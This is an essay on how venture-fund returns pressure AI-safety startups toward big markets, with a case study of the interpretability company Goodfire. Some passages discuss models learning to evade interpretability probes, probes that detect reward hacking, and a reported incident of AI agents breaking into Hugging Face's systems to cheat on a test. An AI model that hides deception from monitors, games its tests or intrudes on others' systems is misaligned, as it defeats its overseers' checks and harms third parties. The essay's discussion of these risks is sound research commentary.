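# Venture fund returns and the pressure on AI safety startups to pursue large markets

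## How venture funds make money and what they need from each company

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. *Risk-Seeking Governance*, by the law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023), reports that fewer than 0.25% of new businesses raise it. Yet venture-backed companies accounted for 47% of stock-market listings from 1995 to 2018, and Amazon, Apple and Google all started with venture capital.

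AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Much of that work began in universities, nonprofit groups and the research departments of large AI developers. Some of it is now done by startups that sell tests of AI models, tools for examining how a model works inside, or insurance for businesses that use AI agents. A "safety-founded company" is one whose founders gave reducing risks from advanced AI as a main reason for starting it. Several have taken venture money.

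Venture funds earn most of their profit from a few companies that become enormous, so they look for companies that could. A good safety product may have only a handful of buyers, the frontier developers (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general AI models). The concern is that founders who need a bigger market may widen the product until it has little to do with safety. A lasting shift of this kind is usually called mission drift. There are also serious arguments in favor of venture funding. It pays for engineers and computing that grants rarely cover, paying customers are some evidence that a safety tool works outside a laboratory, and a tool can't protect anyone unless someone buys it. The strength of the arguments on each side depends on how much a fund needs to earn from each company.

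### The fund and its investors

A venture firm raises a fund from limited partners, mostly large institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. The firm's partners usually choose the companies over the first few years and then wait. A fund is planned to last about ten years but often runs longer. Walker, who runs the research team at Carta, points out in *What Top 10 Percent VC Fund Performance Actually Looks Like* that funds started in 2017 still have time left to run after about eight years. Carta keeps share registers for startups and funds.

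According to Broughman and Wansley, the firm typically earns a yearly fee of 2% of the fund and a 20% share of its profits, called carried interest. On a $250 million fund, a flat 2% fee comes to $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years, which leaves $200 million to invest. The firm receives carried interest only after the limited partners get their $250 million back. Because the firm shares in gains but not losses, its carried interest behaves like an option, which becomes more valuable as risk rises.

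A venture fund generally can't turn its stake in a company into money until the company reaches an exit, which is either a sale of the company or a stock-market listing.

Startups raise money in rounds, starting with a small seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. In each round the company issues new shares, and their price implies a value for the whole company. That value, including the new money, is the post-money valuation. For example, an investor who pays $16 million for 20% of a company values it at $80 million post-money. Existing shareholders then own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026), published in July 2026, gives medians for software companies that had raised money in the previous six months.

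| Round | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1m | $24.3m | 18% |
| Series A | $14.4m | $80m | 18% |
| Series B | $25m | $191m | 12% |
| Series C | nearly $40m | $391m | under 10% |
| Series D | $63m | $789m | 8% |

### What one company has to be worth

This section uses a $250 million fund as its reference. The fund buys 20% of a company and invests no more in it later. The company then raises three more rounds, selling about 14.5% of itself to new investors in each, which reduces the fund's share to 20% × (1 − 0.145)³, or 12.5%.

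For that 12.5% to be worth $250 million, the company must be worth $250 million ÷ 0.125, or $2 billion. Investors call this a fund-returning exit because the proceeds from one company equal the whole fund.

The 12.5% stake is realistic. At Walker's median dilution rates, a fund that bought 20% at the seed round would hold about 13% after Series C and about 12% after Series D. A fund that entered at Series A would hold between 14% and 15% after Series D, and would need a company worth about $1.7 billion. Dilution has been falling, which helps funds that already own shares. Walker's *State of Private Markets* puts median dilution across seed to Series C at about 16% at the end of 2025, down from 19% two years before.

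By contrast, terms that leave founders with more of their company raise the exit a fund needs, because the fund starts with a smaller stake. Broughman and Wansley cite research in which the average share that startups sold to outside investors at Series A fell from 46% in 2002 to 30% in 2019. If one fund had bought the entire round and then gone through the same three dilutions, it would have needed an exit of about $870 million with a 46% stake and $1.3 billion with a 30% stake. A fund that starts with 20% needs $2 billion.

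Only returning the investors' money after ten years is a poor result, and funds commonly aim to triple it. For a $250 million fund that owns 12.5% of each company at exit, tripling the money before the profit share takes $750 million of proceeds, or $6 billion of company value. For the limited partners to receive $750 million after the firm takes its 20% of the profit, the fund has to collect $875 million, which requires $7 billion of company value. That value can come from one company or from three worth about $2.3 billion each.

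Walker estimates that only the top 10% to 15% of funds exceed a threefold return, depending on the year they started. In Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, the median fund from 2017 had a total value of 1.89 times the money paid in. The top quarter began at 2.53 times and the top tenth at 4.08. Part of that value is in investments the funds have not yet sold.

If a safety company sold for $200 million, its founders would be rich, but the reference fund, with 12.5% of the company at the sale, would receive $25 million, a tenth of the fund's size. At the median Series A price of $16 million for a 20% stake, the $200 million the fund has to invest would buy only twelve stakes. Even if all twelve companies sold for $200 million, the fund would collect $300 million and its investors would make about 16% in total over the decade. A $25 million fund with the same 12.5% stake would get its money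 back from one such sale, which is one reason small safety-minded funds can back companies that larger ones pass over.

A company's exit value depends on its revenue, which is limited by the size of its market. Suppose buyers pay ten times yearly revenue for a company, a revenue multiple of ten. A $2 billion exit then requires $200 million of yearly revenue. If the company can win a fifth of its addressable market (the yearly revenue it could earn if every plausible customer bought its product), that market has to be about $1 billion. At a multiple of five, it has to be about $2 billion. Both the multiple and the market share are assumptions, and changing either can greatly change the required market size.

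### How unevenly the returns fall

Most companies in a venture fund don't have even modest exits, so the fund depends on a few very large ones. The blog post *venture capital is not even a home run business* (2016) describes an early example, Kleiner Perkins's first fund, raised in 1972. The fund held $7 million and made 17 investments. Two of them, the computer maker Tandem and the biotechnology company Genentech, each returned more than a hundred times the money invested and together produced 90% of the fund's returns.

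Returns in larger samples are similarly skewed. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, published data on over 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013, compiled by Correlation Ventures, a firm that chooses its investments partly by algorithm. Of these financings, 65% returned less than the money invested, 10% returned at least five times that amount and 4% at least ten times. Levine, a venture investor, had expected something closer to the industry's rule of thumb, in which a third of companies fail, a third return the money and a third do well. He estimated that a $100 million fund with 20 companies and average results would collect about $206 million before fees, or roughly 10% a year. On average, such a fund would have only 0.8 companies that return at least ten times the investment, so its result depends mostly on whether it has one or none.

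Correlation later repeated the exercise on over 27,000 financings from 2009 to 2018. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine 2019) reports that almost two thirds lost money and fewer than 4% returned ten times the investment or more, despite a decade of strong markets. Both counts are of financings, so a company that raised five rounds can appear five times.

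Horsley Bridge, which invests in many venture funds, has somewhat better figures. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, analysed its records of about 7,000 investments since 1985. About 6% of them produced about 60% of total returns, and roughly half returned less than they cost. Horsley Bridge selects its funds, so the funds in this sample are probably above average. Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, also found that the best funds lose money on individual companies more often than good funds do, but make up for it with larger gains on their winners. Investments that returned at least ten times their cost averaged almost 70 times in the best funds and about 20 times in good ones.

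All of this comes from people in the industry. Norwegian tax records offer an independent check, and they capture failures that commercial databases tend to miss. *Are Some Angels Better than Others?* (Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to follow private individuals' investments in startups from 2003 to 2018. More than a third of completed investments were a total loss, and only about a quarter made a profit. The top 1% returned fifty times the money invested, while the average investment returned about twice the money. These investors are individuals in one small country, so the numbers may not carry over to American funds, but the skew is at least as strong.

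### The power law and its mean

Statisticians describe venture returns with a power law, a distribution in which a few investments produce most of the total gain and the typical one returns little. The exponent determines how quickly returns become rarer as they get larger, so a lower exponent means very large returns are more common.

Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, who work at the seed investor Moonfire Ventures, drew on the samples above and on their own firm's records. They settled on an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the investment. The share of investments that return more than x times the money is then

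(x ÷ 0.35)^(−1.05)

At x = 1, the formula gives 33%, so two thirds of investments lose money, which is close to Correlation's count. At x = 10, it gives about 3%. The median is 0.35 × 2^(1/1.05), or about 0.68, so half of all investments return less than 68 cents on the dollar. The formula underestimates how common decent but unspectacular outcomes are. It puts about 6% of investments above five times the money, while Correlation found 10%.

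The mean is harder to estimate. The formula gives (1.05 ÷ 0.05) × 0.35, or 7.35 times the money, which is implausibly high for venture capital. Almost two thirds of that comes from the portion of returns above 1,000 times the money. Capping each return at a chosen ceiling gives more believable figures. The last column below applies them to the reference fund, with $200 million invested and a 20% profit share.

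| Highest return allowed | Mean return on money invested | Limited partners' return on money committed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000x | 2.6x | 1.9x |
| 50x | 1.9x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 1.4x | 1.1x |

The last row matters most for companies in small markets. If a fund picks with average skill and none of its companies can return more than ten times the money invested, its investors get back $1.10 for each dollar after a decade. When the ceiling is 1,000 times, the 3% of investments that return more than ten times supply more than half of all proceeds.

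Farina and colleagues raise two objections to their own fit. The first is that its floor of 0.35 is too high, because most losing investments return close to nothing. In simulations they stretch the losses down to zero, which lowers each mean in the table by roughly another 0.16. The second is that the formula puts no limit on returns, while the best investments of the past two decades have returned between 50 and 1,000 times the money invested. They mention one exception, the first outside investment in Google, which returned an estimated 20,000 times. The results are also sensitive to the exponent. When they raise it to 2.3 in a pessimistic scenario, the share of investments returning more than ten times drops from 3% to about 1.3%.

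The same exponent, 2.3, appears in data from AngelList, a platform for investing in startups. In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, Othman (2020) examined 1,808 investments made before Series C, valued as of June 2019. Othman fitted the curve only to the investments that were making money, so the two exponents do not measure quite the same thing, and many of the gains were still on paper. The power law fit better than the main alternative, a log-normal curve, which would make a return above 100 times the investment virtually impossible, although the AngelList data included one.

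Othman's conclusion goes against the advice of the investor Peter Thiel, whose early stake in Facebook returned about 2,200 times its cost. Thiel advises funds to hold seven or eight companies and to pick only those that could return the whole fund. Othman drew random ten-company portfolios from the AngelList data and compared them with equal stakes in every company. After fees, buying every company beat about 74% of the portfolios. If winners are so rare and hard to spot, a fund might do better to own more companies and put less weight on how big each one looks at the start. It would still depend on very large successes for its profit, but it would have less reason to turn away a company whose market seems small today.

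### A likely sale against a small chance of a giant

Suppose a company can follow one of two plans. It can build a specialised product, with an 80% chance of selling itself for $200 million. Or it can pursue a much larger market, with a 5% chance of a $5 billion exit and otherwise nothing.

With a 12.5% stake, the reference fund would receive $25 million from the sale or $625 million from the giant. Weighted by probability, the sale is worth $20 million to the fund and the giant $31 million. The fund earns more on average from the riskier plan whenever the chance of the giant exceeds 3.2%.

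The profit share gives the firm's partners a further incentive to favor the larger exit. If the rest of the portfolio has returned $150 million, the $200 million sale raises the total to $175 million. Carried interest begins at $250 million, so the partners earn nothing from the sale. The $5 billion exit raises the total to $775 million and pays them $105 million.

A founder who owns 10% of the company and has $1 million in savings would make an average of $16 million from the sale plan and $25 million from the gamble. A founder who cared only about averages would agree with the fund, but most people don't value money that way. A standard assumption in economics is a relative risk aversion of one, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth the same as the last. A founder with those preferences would accept about $10 million in cash in place of the sale plan, and about $360,000 in place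 of the gamble. They would prefer the gamble only if the chance of the company becoming a giant reached 39%.

The figures in this example are invented, but real founders' payoffs follow a similar distribution. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 180,000 founders of American venture-backed companies from 1987 to 2021. About 84% received nothing at exit, and the top 2% received 80% of the value. A founder with a risk aversion of one would value these uncertain payoffs at 13% of their average.

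Funds spread their risk better than founders do, though less well than people sometimes assume. If all twelve companies in the reference fund took the 5% gamble independently, there would be a 54% chance of all twelve failing. The limited partners can bear that because venture capital is a small part of what they own. But the firm's partners have to raise another fund, which would be difficult after twelve failures.

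### What investors look for

Venture funds depend on companies that become very large, but few firms name market as the most important factor in choosing an investment. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. Of those firms, 47% named the management team as the most important factor, while 13% named product, 10% business model and 8% market.

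Market size matters more to the investors an AI startup is likely to meet. It was the top factor for 15% of firms in California, compared with 5% elsewhere in the United States, and for 13% of information technology investors. Among large funds, 11% named it, compared with 5% of small ones. In each of these groups, far more named the team.

People may misreport their own reasons, but an experiment supports the same conclusion. Bernstein and others, cited by Gompers and colleagues, randomly varied the information individual startup investors saw about companies. The average investor reacted more strongly to information about the founders than to signs of commercial progress.

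Market size may still be an entry requirement, even though few firms rank it first. About 68% of firms called the market important. A firm considers about 100 companies for each one it backs, and it may discard those with small markets early, then choose among the rest by team. We can't tell from a ranking of factors whether this happens. Investors may also consider market size when they judge a team, since praising a founder's ambition partly means praising the market the founder wants.

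Venture firms that measure returns as a multiple of the money invested said they require 5.5 times on average, and the early-stage firms among them 7.5 times. The average investment returns far less, so these figures are best read as what a company must be able to return if things go well. With the reference fund's dilution, a return of 7.5 times requires an exit at twelve times the post-money valuation of the round in which the fund bought its shares.

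Higher valuations therefore require larger exits. According to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), a typical startup outside AI raises its Series A at a valuation of about $55 million, and a company building foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) at around $300 million. Twelve times those valuations is $660 million and $3.6 billion. Valuations of the most sought-after seed companies have risen even faster. Walker reports that the cutoff for the top 5% of seed rounds rose from $72 million to $200 million in the year to mid-2026. A safety-founded company that accepts a $200 million valuation at its first round needs an exit of about $2.4 billion to give its first-round investors 7.5 times their money. Its founders give up less of the company for each dollar they raise, but their investors will count fewer outcomes as a success.

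### Selection and pressure

A venture-backed safety company may turn toward a large market for at least two reasons. Funds may have selected founders who already wanted that market, or investors may have pressured the founders into changing course after investing. Only in the second case did the funding change the company's direction, though selection still affects which kinds of safety company exist.

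There is good evidence that selection matters. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 49% of firms said that choosing the right companies contributed most to the value they create, while 27% said their work with companies after investing did. Founders also select themselves. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, worked out who would rationally accept the odds of a venture-backed startup and concluded that these startups attract people with more tolerance for risk, more savings and more optimism about their product. Broughman and Wansley quote the investor Josh Kopelman on founders who decline venture funding. He says "I sell jet fuel" and that some people don't want to build a jet.

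Broughman and Wansley put more weight on pressure, or at least on persuasion. They argue that investors look for founders who like risk but can't find enough of them, so they offer cautious founders a bargain. The founders pursue rapid growth at high risk. In exchange, they can sell some of their shares early if the company grows, keep their jobs if it struggles, and expect a soft landing if it fails. Investors usually hold shares with a liquidation preference, a right to be paid a set amount from a sale before ordinary shareholders, which makes a modest sale less attractive to the founder. Because investors provide the money in stages, a founder who ignores the board also risks losing support in the next round.

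This theory is illustrated with examples, but it isn't tested by observing the same founder with and without investors. In one example, a lawsuit over the software company Good Technology, ordinary shareholders alleged that directors from venture firms had refused a stock-market listing because it would not have earned those firms any carried interest, and then held out for a richer exit that never came. If the allegation is right, carried interest influenced a real board's decisions much as it does in the $200 million example.

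Investors have less formal power to impose such choices than they once did. Broughman and Wansley cite figures showing that venture capitalists controlled 37% of startup boards after Series A in 2002 and 10% in 2017. They also replace founders less often. One study from the 1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives were gone within 40 months, while among companies first funded between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had an outside chief executive after four years. Earlier research by Kaplan and others, cited by Gompers and colleagues, found that venture-backed companies that reached the stock market had changed their managers more than their line of business. Because that research covers only successful companies, it reveals little about those that changed direction and failed, but it is evidence against the idea that investors routinely push companies out of their original market.

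Investors also influence companies in ways that founders welcome. In the survey, 87% of firms said they give strategic guidance and 69% said they introduce customers. An introduction to a large bank may be the help a safety company wanted, and it may also be the first step toward selling general AI software to banks. Founders can anticipate this influence and enlarge their plans before they meet investors, which falls between selection and pressure. Dated records are the best way to distinguish selection from pressure. If a founder was already describing a large market before the first round, selection is the more likely explanation. A new product soon after a round, or investor directors blocking a reasonable sale, would be evidence of pressure.

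## Goodfire: interpretability sold as a way to design AI models

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models. It described its business publicly at each funding round, so we can date changes in its target market. Its founders started it to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and it is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It raised $207 million between August 2024 and February 2026. In November 2026, news came out that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

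### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. Nobody writes the rules it follows, so its developers can inspect every weight and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the network produces its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes researchers from Goodfire, Google DeepMind and several universities, describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals.

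Language models consistently say yes when asked whether a person who has had four drinks should drive the group home if everyone else has had eight. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a mid-2026 podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, covers how a researcher at the company traced this mistake to a single neuron, one of the network's small units of calculation. The neuron became more active as the number of drinks rose, but not active enough. When the researcher increased the neuron's activity, the model gave the right answer, with no side effects.

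Few problems in a model can be traced to a single neuron, because a network usually spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron plays a part in many concepts. One way to separate the concepts is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the first one's activity into "features". Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* explains that each feature represents a concept, and that features combine into circuits that carry out a calculation. A feature might correspond to sarcasm, or to a user asking for computer code.

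Researchers can use what they find to build a probe, a small program that reads the network's activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is making something up. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature as the model runs to steer its behavior.

Interpretability tools appeal to people working on AI safety because a model's internal activity might reveal that it is deceiving its testers even when its answers look fine. A bank or a drug company can use the same tools to find out why its model makes mistakes. Whether Goodfire has drifted from its purpose depends a good deal on how much these uses overlap.

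### From debugging tool to design platform

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, and Balsam had worked together at a recruiting startup. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, both left in 2023 because they thought reducing AI risk was the most important problem to work on. That December, Ho published an essay arguing that for-profit organizations could grow much faster than nonprofits and draw on different sources of money. He also argued that working on near-term safety problems would put startups in a position to work on long-term ones. Ho and Balsam started Goodfire in June 2024 with Tom McGrath, who had helped found Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

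They raised a $7 million seed round two months later, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described tools that would let developers "understand, edit, and debug AI models" and an aim to "mitigate catastrophic risks". The customers were software developers whose models weren't behaving as they wanted. Lightspeed's partner already had a larger market in mind and called interpretability a "critical layer of the AI stack", which would mean that everyone who builds with AI would use it.

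Goodfire released its first product, Ember, in December 2024. Customers could send text to two versions of Meta's freely available Llama language model, see which features became active, and turn them up or down. Early users included Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, and two AI testing firms, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

Ember could not have supported a large company at its listed prices. Contrary Research gives a top price of $1.90 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), for the larger model, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organization. A customer using that model at the limit all year would have paid about $50,000, so a thousand such customers would have brought in only $50 million a year, although big customers could presumably have negotiated a higher limit.

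The controls also had a technical weakness. Too little steering did nothing, and too much produced gibberish. Balsam later attributed this to concepts often lying along curves inside a network. The days of the week, for example, form a circle, so pushing a model in a straight line from Monday toward Friday takes it through the middle of the circle, which does not correspond to any day.

In April 2025, Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million Series A, which Anthropic joined. Contrary Research puts the valuation at $200 million. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* called Ember a "universal, model-agnostic platform", and Menlo's investor spoke of helping "enterprises" control their AI systems. Goodfire also promised that customers could discover new knowledge hidden in their models. That claim drew on its work with the Arc Institute, the nonprofit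 that built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire's researchers had found features in Evo 2 that matched known parts of the genome, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene.

B Capital led the next round, $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in February 2026. By then the product had become a "model design environment". Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* listed two main uses for it, the "intentional design" of models and scientific discovery, and called interpretability "the core toolkit for digital biology". The environment, marketed as Silico, includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, promises better predictions and learning from less data, as well as explanations of what went wrong. By September, the company's website advertised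 separate versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

In eighteen months, the intended customer had gone from a developer debugging a language model to anyone who trains a model of any kind.

Investors may have encouraged this, but most of the ideas were there before the larger rounds. Goodfire announced the Arc partnership in February 2025. In March, a month before the Menlo round, it said its mission was to "thoughtfully design superintelligent AI" and bring about a new era of scientific progress. McGrath's interest in learning from models predates the company. At DeepMind, he worked on a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, and taught them to a grandmaster.

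These dates suggest that investors selected Goodfire for its mission rather than pressuring it to adopt that mission, but this is only an inference. Lightspeed had been a shareholder for seven months by March 2025 and could have influenced the mission statement. The founders could also have guessed what the next investors would want to hear.

Other interpretability startups have gone into similar markets with much less money. Contrary Research describes three: Tilde, which raised $8 million and works on improving several kinds of models; Reticular, which interprets models of proteins; and Wisent, which had raised at most £500,000 and sells guardrails to developers. All three have outside investors, so they don't show what founders would choose without any. But Wisent picked the same kind of customer as Goodfire, which has $200 million, probably because those are the customers available.

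Goodfire's sales material has changed more than its research. Silico's product page has nothing about catastrophic risk, but in September 2026 the company's *Models know when they're reward hacking* presented probes that detect a central worry in AI safety, an AI agent gaming its measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire also offers grants for safety researchers to use Silico. This roughly matches the prediction in Ho's essay that a commercial product would help pay for work on longer-term risks.

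### What the results are worth to a customer

Goodfire's main demonstration on language models aimed to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. The company reports that it halved them in one model. Its researchers first trained a probe to detect hallucinations from the model's internal activity. They then used the probe's output as the score in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce text that scores higher.

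The model could learn to fool the probe during training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by McGrath, describes the safeguard against this. The probe read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could improve its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its internals. McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

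Almost any business that uses a language model would like fewer hallucinations, so this result has a wide market. A low price would also help. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports a cost per intervention about 90 times lower than using another language model as a judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks, though these are the company's own figures. But most of the businesses that would benefit rent their models from a frontier developer and can't retrain them using their internals, so the developer is the natural buyer.

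Companies that train or adapt their own models are easier for Goodfire to reach. Goodfire offers them a method it calls predictive data debugging. The customer runs its training data through a model whose features are known, looks for active concepts that it didn't mean to teach, and traces them to particular examples. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models and training data in full, described how Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and test fixes without losing the wider gains from training. This account is useful support from outside Goodfire, though Ai2 was also promoting its own models.

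Goodfire worked with Prima Mente on a model of the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Goodfire examined the model and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It calls this the first major natural-science finding to come from reverse-engineering a large AI model. The finding's commercial value is hard to judge because a biomarker must be validated in patients before anyone can sell a test based on it, and the profit might go to the test's owner, with Goodfire earning only a fee. In materials science, the company says its methods produced about 30% more viable candidate materials with the desired properties.

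Goodfire's larger promise is that customers will be able to design a model's behavior precisely, but Balsam was more cautious about this than Goodfire is on its sales pages. Balsam compared a trained network to an old code base and told The Cognitive Revolution that the field had become good at reading it, while rewriting it remained an open problem. Balsam considers steering "cheating" because it proves that a mechanism matters without producing a model that works properly by itself. Goodfire has made some progress on rewriting, such as making a language model forget German while keeping its Dutch.

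Some researchers doubt the whole approach. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that years of effort had given little insight into how AI behaves, because the field rests on a mistaken assumption. It noted that Google DeepMind had announced in March 2025 that it was giving this work lower priority. Goodfire's results since then are evidence against the strongest version of that criticism, but a large developer's loss of interest is a commercial problem even if the developer is wrong.

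In October 2026, the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay arguing that neural networks may be easier to understand than most people think. It drew praise and skepticism from other researchers, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. If Cammarata is right, Goodfire's tools should become cheaper to run and more reliable. Competitors and in-house teams would also find it easier to build their own.

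### Revenue

Goodfire has disclosed no revenue, and most of what we know about its income comes from the interview with Balsam. The host said its earlier deals with very large companies were worth seven figures each. Balsam did not dispute this and said Goodfire would keep sending its researchers to work inside customers' teams, which costs far more than delivering software.

An individual subscription to Silico costs $1,000 a month and includes enough credit to run five to ten automated experiments a week. Subscribers can also spend the credit on computing. "We're not currently making significant money at this price," Balsam said. Silico's agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of each subscription presumably goes to those companies. Users include Baseten, which studies how to run models more efficiently, and Prime Intellect, which is automating the later stages of training.

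If buyers pay ten times yearly revenue for a company, as in the earlier example, Goodfire would need $125 million in yearly revenue to justify its $1.25 billion valuation. That equals about 10,400 Silico subscriptions or 125 contracts of $1 million each. In mid-2025, Contrary Research reported that hundreds of researchers were using Ember. Goodfire's investors were evidently paying for future growth, as venture investors usually do.

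Contrary Research estimates spending on "explainable AI" at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030, a market large enough for that growth. But the label includes a lot of software for auditing decisions and checking fairness, much of which doesn't analyze the inside of a neural network. The estimate is therefore better read as spending on related problems than as Goodfire's addressable market.

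### Why frontier developers are "terrible customers"

Frontier AI developers have the most to spend on understanding AI models. When Goodfire announced its plans in February 2026, some people in the AI safety community assumed that it intended to sell to these developers, and objected. McGrath replied to several critics in a public online discussion, writing that frontier developers are "terrible customers" from a commercial standpoint and that sales to them were highly unlikely for most of Goodfire's training methods.

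McGrath's first reason was that there are so few of these developers. Each would want exclusive use of a good technique, so Goodfire could sell it only once, and that sale would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. But the more a developer had to pay, the more it would gain by doing the work itself, and the technology is close to what it already does well. A new training method would also probably require large changes to the developer's systems, and Goodfire could hardly negotiate those changes without revealing how the method worked.

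For example, suppose a technique would save a developer $200 million a year, and the developer could reproduce it in three months with ten researchers who each cost $2 million a year. Copying it would cost $5 million in pay and $50 million in savings lost during those three months. The developer should therefore pay at most $55 million for a technique worth $200 million a year, and Goodfire would receive that payment only once if the deal is exclusive.

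Frontier developers do have the skills to work on interpretability themselves. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both employ interpretability researchers, and Balsam said both already use probes as guardrails on their models. Contrary Research listed in-house teams among the main risks to Goodfire's business, along with large companies hiring away startups' staff and free tools from open-source groups.

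One critic accepted most of this but asked where Goodfire's investors expected to make their money. The profit seemed to be in training frontier models, and the critic found it hard to see who besides frontier developers would pay so much for better training methods, unless investors expected many smaller, specialized models. The critic also doubted that the drawbacks of having frontier developers as customers would deter startups for long. A startup could begin with a small partnership and later sell itself to its partner, which would remove the problems of exclusivity and secrecy.

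Goodfire's later products suggest that specialized models are the plan. Silico is for companies that train their own language, protein or robot vision models, and Balsam has said more people should be building models. None of the investors has published a forecast, so any claim that they had the same plan in February is an inference.

The critics' other objection was that training a model against an interpretability tool can make the tool less useful for safety. Suppose a probe finds that a model is planning to deceive its users, and the developer trains the model until the probe stops reacting. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to plan deception in a form that the probe misses. In the second case, the developer still has a deceptive model but can no longer use the probe to detect the deception. People who worry about this call such training "the most forbidden technique".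 One critic thought that a company whose main offer was this kind of training would make interpretability harder for everyone.

McGrath's essay had discussed this objection, and the frozen copy in the hallucination work is part of the answer. Another part is to choose what a model learns from each example instead of penalizing it afterward. McGrath's example is a model trained on correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches both the arithmetic and the style. Goodfire can estimate how strongly each example pushes each feature, and wants the model to learn the arithmetic but not the style. Blocking the pirate features fails because the model finds another way to represent the style, but McGrath says other methods have worked in experiments so far.

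McGrath also proposed keeping two sets of tools. Developers would use the faster ones during training and save slower, more thorough ones for a final test, so that the model never trained against that test. McGrath admitted that many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks store concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others too.

In the discussion, McGrath endorsed using these methods in a risky setting, such as a frontier training run, only if there were a strong solution to this problem of separating training from testing. McGrath also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

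But McGrath would not promise to turn away frontier developers altogether. Some products, such as monitors for finished models, seemed almost certainly harmless to sell, and there might be modest training tools that helped alignment without adding much capability. The last reason, which is harder to reconcile with the business, was that a safety technique does no good unless the most powerful models use it. If Goodfire found one that met its conditions, it would want frontier developers to have it. McGrath said it was still unclear how that would happen.

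The exchange changed some minds a little. The same critic had expected Goodfire to start selling these methods to frontier developers almost immediately, and welcomed the news that it would not. The critic also agreed that somebody should measure how well separate training and testing tools work, but did not think Goodfire was the best organization to do it, given its commercial focus and the non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret, that it had asked employees to sign. McGrath replied that such agreements were no longer part of the standard paperwork and accepted that the company would lose some trust over the matter.

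McGrath and the critic also disagreed about how much these training methods matter to the business. McGrath confirmed another commenter's view that the methods were one of several directions and not crucial to profitability. The critic had heard the opposite from people who had worked with Goodfire. The company's February announcement lists intentional design first among its two uses, but describes training as something it was only "beginning to invest more energy into".

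By mid-2026, the evidence on the technical question was still mixed. Balsam said that models sometimes evade the probe and sometimes don't, perhaps depending on the kind and length of training. Balsam opposed a blanket ban, arguing that there is no believable way to align a model without shaping its training.

### OpenAI's interest and what a sale would pay

The critic's guess about an acquisition was nearly right. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In July, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models,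 while looking for ways to cheat on a test. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The table shows what a $5 billion sale would have paid investors. It assumes both valuations are post-money because companies usually announce them that way, though neither Goodfire nor Contrary Research says whether they are. It accounts for dilution from the 2026 round, but not for shares issued to employees or any special rights attached to the investors' shares.

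| Round | Money invested | Share bought | Share at sale | Proceeds | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $50m | 25% | 22% | $1.1bn | 22x |
| February 2026 | $150m | 12% | 12% | $600m | 4x |

If the $200 million was the value before the new money came in, the 2025 investors bought only 20% of the company, and their multiple falls to about 18.

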